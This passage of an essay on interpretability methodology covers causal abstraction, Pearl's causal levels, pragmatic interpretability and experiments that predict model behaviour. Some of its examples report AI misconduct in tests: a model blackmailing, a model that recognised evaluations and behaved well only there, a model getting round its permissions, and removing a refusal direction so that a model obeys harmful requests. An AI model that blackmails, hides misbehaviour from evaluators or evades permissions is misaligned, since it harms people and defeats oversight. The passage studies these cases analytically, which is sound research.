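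Under this standard, an explanation must match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Suppose one program adds up the numbers from 1 to n by keeping a running total, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. The formula predicts every output of the first program but does not describe how that program works, because the program never multiplies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the formula behaviourally faithful to the first program but not explanatorily faithful.

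They also adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, copying in activations from another input should be able to make the model treat a false sentence as true. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information.

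The standard excludes some good explanations. The robot in Mahato and Ren's experiment failed more often because a black rectangle covered part of its camera image, and one can know this without knowing anything about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that other kinds of explanation are useful, and that their own may not suffice for systems in which several models work together or use outside tools. They also admit that their project depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn.

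### A small example of causal abstraction

To say that a network follows an algorithm, one needs a test of whether the causes in the network match the steps of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues base their test on causal abstraction. Their main example is a puzzle with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple program solves it in three steps:

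- B₁ = 1 if the first pair match, and 0 if they differ
- B₂ = 1 if the second pair match, and 0 if they differ
- answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂

Now take a small network, simplified from theirs, whose inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1:

- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- output = |H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄|, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no"

H₁ and H₂ are equal exactly when the first pair match, so these two units together could serve as B₁, although no single unit in this network does. H₃ and H₄ could serve as B₂ in the same way.

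An interchange intervention tests this mapping by copying values from one run into another. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair match and the second differ, so the network answers "no". On (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differ, with H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 0. If we copy those two values into the first run, the output becomes |1 + 0 − 1 − 0| = 0, or "yes". The program also answers "yes" if we set B₁ to 0, because B₂ is already 0. If the network and the program agree after every such swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Otherwise, researchers report the share of swaps on which they agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

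A probe could have detected information about the first pair in H₁ and H₂ even if nothing later in the network depended on them. The swaps show that the output does depend on them, in the way the program requires.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy because they spread information across many units. Geiger and others could not match the program to separate groups of units in a network that had learned this puzzle. They did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them by new directions instead of by individual units.

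### Mappings that do the computing

Rotation seems harmless, but other ways of redescribing a network are not. Geiger and colleagues imagine a machine that works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair match, but nothing later in the machine reads this record, so changing it has no more effect on the answer than moving a barometer's needle has on the weather. Yet if we define B₂ as "the record agrees with the final answer", the machine implements the three-step program. Forcing B₁ to a new value then means changing both the record and the rule by which the machine computes its answer. Few people would say that this machine solves the puzzle by comparing the two pairs.

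*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a much more general result under a few assumptions. If researchers may use any mapping, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, each layer can lead to every possible output, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

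This result is possible because, if a layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, compute B₁ from it, and produce activations that lead to the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with probes, where the more complex probe did well by memorising arbitrary labels.

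Sutter and colleagues also tried this on Pythia language models. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible non-linear mappings, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations and similar linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

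Allowing only linear mappings therefore gives a sensible result in this case. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some do not. They see no principled way to choose between a strict limit, which could make researchers miss a real algorithm, and a loose one, which lets researchers find an algorithm anywhere.

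The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that a mapping fitted to some inputs would work on others. For one algorithm in the pairs puzzle, even the non-linear mappings stayed at about 50% accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very unnatural mapping, because we can still use the mapping to control the output. They deny that every such claim explains much. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the relations within the two pairs. We should then expect the child to cope with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, our explanation was wrong or too broad. A mapping fitted to shapes and faces, with no regard for how the child thinks, would give no reason to expect success with arrows. This seems the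 right reply to the theorem. It also means that causal abstraction is not a sufficient standard, because a good explanation must hold for new cases.

### Pearl's three levels

A claim can be justified even if it falls well short of describing a full mechanism. In *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask only that researchers claim no more than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question.

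| Level | A question about the barometer | A claim about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Are storms more common on days when the needle falls? | The probe's score tends to be high before failures |
| Intervention | Are storms more common if someone forces the needle down? | Steering along this direction raises the failure rate |
| Counterfactual | Would today's storm have come if the needle had stuck? | This run failed because of X |

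Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. In the earlier example with 10,000 days, the difference between the first two levels is

P(storm | needle falls) = 0.68, but P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.125

where "do" means that someone makes the needle fall. No amount of data for the first number would reveal the second without further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. At the first level, a probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. At the second, an experiment can show that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. It does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new attempts to trick the model. Claims at the third level are about whether a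 particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had obeyed.

Claims of the form "it failed because of X" belong to the third level, but the usual evidence for them is a steering result from the second. The blackmail test shows how much that evidence can establish. Steering away from "desperate" lowered the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 22% to 0%. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for omitted influences, the share of unsteered blackmail cases that this would have prevented is at least

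(0.22 − 0) / 0.22 = 1

If the rates are taken at face value, the steering would have prevented every case. This counterfactual claim about the steering does not establish that the model blackmailed anyone because of desperation. Steering towards "calm" also lowered the rate to 0%, and any of these directions may overlap with something else.

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims about models are mostly unverifiable without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about the effect of a definite change to the activations, because researchers can make that change and rerun the network on the same prompt. (This is harder for long answers, because a small early difference can change everything after it.) The objection is much stronger for claims about a concept such as desperation, because researchers then have to know that the altered activations correspond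 to desperation and nothing else.

They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet would separate them immediately. Similarly, several hypotheses about a direction may fit every experiment so far, until someone finds an intervention for which they predict different results. The three levels indicate what kind of evidence a claim needs, but not which intervention would distinguish the hypotheses.

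### Explanation without causes

The standards so far assume that networks contain causes, which Buijsman denies in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. A trained model is a mathematical function that many different computers can run. Each computer contains physical causes, such as electrical charges in its chips, but someone who asks why a model gave an answer is usually asking about the function. Numbers do not cause other numbers, so Buijsman concludes that explanations of models are strictly non-causal.

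He nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's account. The output would have been different with a different input, and the function would have been different with different training data. Woodward's four conditions for an intervention still make sense if we replace "causes" with "determines". Changing an input, for example, affects the output only through the function.

Accounts of explanation that drop causes face the same problem that the flagpole raised for Hempel. Equations can be solved in either direction, and some methods calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output. If an input explains an output because the output depends on it, it is unclear why the output doesn't also explain the input. Some philosophers answer that many inputs can give the same output, so the dependence runs only one way. Buijsman rejects this because, once we specify what counts as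 the smallest change, there may be only one input that fits.

Buijsman's own solution is that programs run in order. Any computer running the model has to read the input before it can produce the output, and overwriting the output does not change the input. This works, but he partly concedes the causal view by grounding that order in the causal steps a physical computer takes to run the program.

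Some explanations of models seem to have no causal direction. Suppose a disease is more common in women than in men. A theorem shows that any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk must then treat the sexes unequally in at least one of three ways. Its estimates are systematically wrong for one sex, or it gives higher average scores to healthy people of one sex than of the other, or it does so for people with the disease. The theorem explains why developers who correct one kind of unfairness find another, whatever network they use, and Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint.

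His view makes little difference to whether indicators explain a system's behaviour, because a model's output does not depend, causally or mathematically, on an ordinary probe's score.

### Usefulness as the standard

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025) described the team's change of direction in a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers judge their work by "proxy tasks", measurable tests on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal, such as evaluating future models reliably.

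The main example is Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a detailed account of how the model recognises tests. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years.

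The team was also disappointed by its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. It had mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and found that better scores did not show what the autoencoders could be used for. It learned more from specific tests. For example, it had expected probes built from the autoencoders' more interpretable features to generalise better to new conditions, but they mostly did not.

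Critics think this standard is incomplete. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* distinguishes between judging a method by how much it teaches researchers about how a model works and judging it by how much it improves a chosen measure. A method can do well on either and badly on the other, and the essay predicts that research judged both ways will end up serving only the measure. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal on practical grounds, because researchers who know the mechanism can decide between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from outside. In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision*, one critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said beforehand how their discoveries would be useful. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

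Another objection, suggested by the Sonnet 4.5 example, is that even a researcher who cares only about usefulness sometimes has to establish a causal claim. The figure of 8% is informative about the unsteered model only if the steering stopped the model from recognising the test. If the steering itself made the model misbehave, the figure is an artefact. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. A measure can also improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, as when the heart drugs suppressed patients' extra beats and more of the patients died. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could score very well in tests and miss strategic deception entirely.

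The pragmatic standard can still include explanation, because Google DeepMind allows research to be tested by whether it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. For example, the claim that a single direction controls refusal implies that removing the direction will make a model obey harmful requests. Two experiments have used predictions to test explanations on a larger scale.

### Causal features under changed conditions

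If a model succeeds at a task by a certain mechanism, we should be able to predict whether it will succeed in unfamiliar conditions by checking for that mechanism. A feature that merely accompanied success in the original conditions may be a less reliable predictor. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. For each of five kinds of task, they chose two changes that should not have mattered but lowered the model's accuracy, such as translating the prompt or adding spelling mistakes.

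Some of their predictors used the model's confidence or ordinary probes on its activations, and others used variables that earlier interchange interventions had located in the model. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether a new prompt has given such a variable a usable value. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second person named. The researchers copied the variable's activations from the new prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then chose the name in the corresponding position, they predicted that it would answer the new prompt correctly.

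The table gives the AUROC of four methods on three of the tasks, before and after one change to each. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| The same, with another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
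| Who received the object? | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| The same, in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| The same, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

In the price task, the last-token probe was better than counterfactual simulation under the original conditions but much worse after the currency format changed. Testing only under the original conditions would therefore have led to choosing the wrong method. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed conditions, and Huang and colleagues reported an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. When they lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task, however, it scored 0.860, compared with 0.931 for the model's confidence in its answer.

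Counterfactual simulation uses different features from an ordinary probe, but it also runs the model several times for each prediction and requires researchers to know the algorithm already. A fairer test of causal features uses the same kind of probe on both sorts of feature. Over the ten changed conditions, the probe on the last token averages 0.714 and the probe on the causal variable averages 0.781. Almost all of that difference comes from six conditions. In the other four, the two probes score nearly the same, probably because the causal variable was found at the last token.

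Causal influence did not guarantee good prediction either. Some activations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer in the interchange tests but did not predict well whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily even when it later makes a mistake. The case is somewhat similar to untreated syphilis, which is part of the cause of paresis but usually does not lead to it.

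The results support Geiger and colleagues' view that the right algorithm helps to predict new cases, and give engineers a practical reason to look for causes. But a predictor that still works when conditions change is not necessarily a cause, because its link with the cause may also hold in the new conditions. For example, a barometer still predicts storms in another country.

### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

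Huang and colleagues predicted whether a model would be right. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested predictions about what would change a model's behaviour. Its criterion is counterfactual simulatability, meaning that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do with a related prompt.

In one example, the model Gemma made a mistake in a function for generating random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names had caused the mistake. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it, and anyone can test this.

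The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to collect thousands of such cases. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model looks through the answers for unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
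4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Because another language model wrote the agent's explanations, Karvonen and colleagues do not assume they are true and use only the measured effects of the edits. If a behaviour occurs about half the time and is measured in 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 25 percentage points, so the method is best at detecting large effects.

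They then used the cases to evaluate tools for reading activations. A predictor, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in most experiments, received the original exchange, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations; or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. All three tools had helped investigators in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered.

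None of the tools helped predictors do better than a predictor that only read the exchange. This was true for two models under study and three families of predictor, even after the researchers varied the settings and tried to help the predictors use the tools better.

The tools sometimes helped. For the mistake with random numbers, the natural-language autoencoder produced a description of Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed towards the misleading names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually included both the suspected feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see. It almost never described one as causing the other, so the predictor had to guess at causes from correlations.

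Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and the tools may be more useful for complex behaviour such as an attempt to fool a grader. Anthropic also uses the tools in its reports on new models to support claims about what a model believed, for example that it regarded getting round its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have got round its permissions had it believed this was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

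They also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. Both improved substantially. They improved even on questions about whether removing a hint would change an answer, although the training data contained no hints. This is more encouraging than Blandfort and Pawar's results on self-description, but a model could improve by learning how prompts generally affect language models, without special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

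### Would a barometer pass?

Douglas's test of new predictions did not rule out the barometer as an explanation of storms, but a test based on interventions can. If a falling needle caused storms, forcing the needle down would make storms more common, and it does not.

However, the answer depends on which interventions we try. Suppose we could stop the atmospheric pressure from dropping. The needle would fall on only 2% of days. Storms normally come on 68% of the days when the needle falls and 5.4% of the days when it does not, so someone who thinks the needle causes storms would expect them on 0.02 × 0.68 + 0.98 × 0.054, or about 6.7% of days. Storms would in fact come on 5% of days. The false explanation predicts this almost as accurately as the true one because the intervention changes both the needle and the weather.

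The same thing can happen with edits to a prompt. An edit that removes a hint may also shorten the prompt or change its tone, and someone who attributes the result to the wrong change will still predict it correctly. Such a test can expose a mere indicator only if some interventions separate the indicator from whatever normally accompanies it. One such intervention would be steering along the part of an emotion vector that does not overlap with the model's representation of the situation.

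A prediction also differs from the fact it predicts. Suppose a trained Qwen model gives a 90% probability that removing a hint would change an answer, and it is right. The fact that the answer depended on the hint helps explain the answer. The 90% probability is only an indicator of what the experiment would show, and it did not influence the answer.

Woodward would count a fact of this kind as an explanation, though perhaps a shallow one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also want to know how the hint acts inside the network. Salmon's sailors could predict the tides from the moon but could not test the effect of moving it. Someone who can predict how edits change a model's behaviour knows more about the causes of that behaviour than the sailors knew about the causes of the tides, but still lacks the kind of account that Newton later gave.
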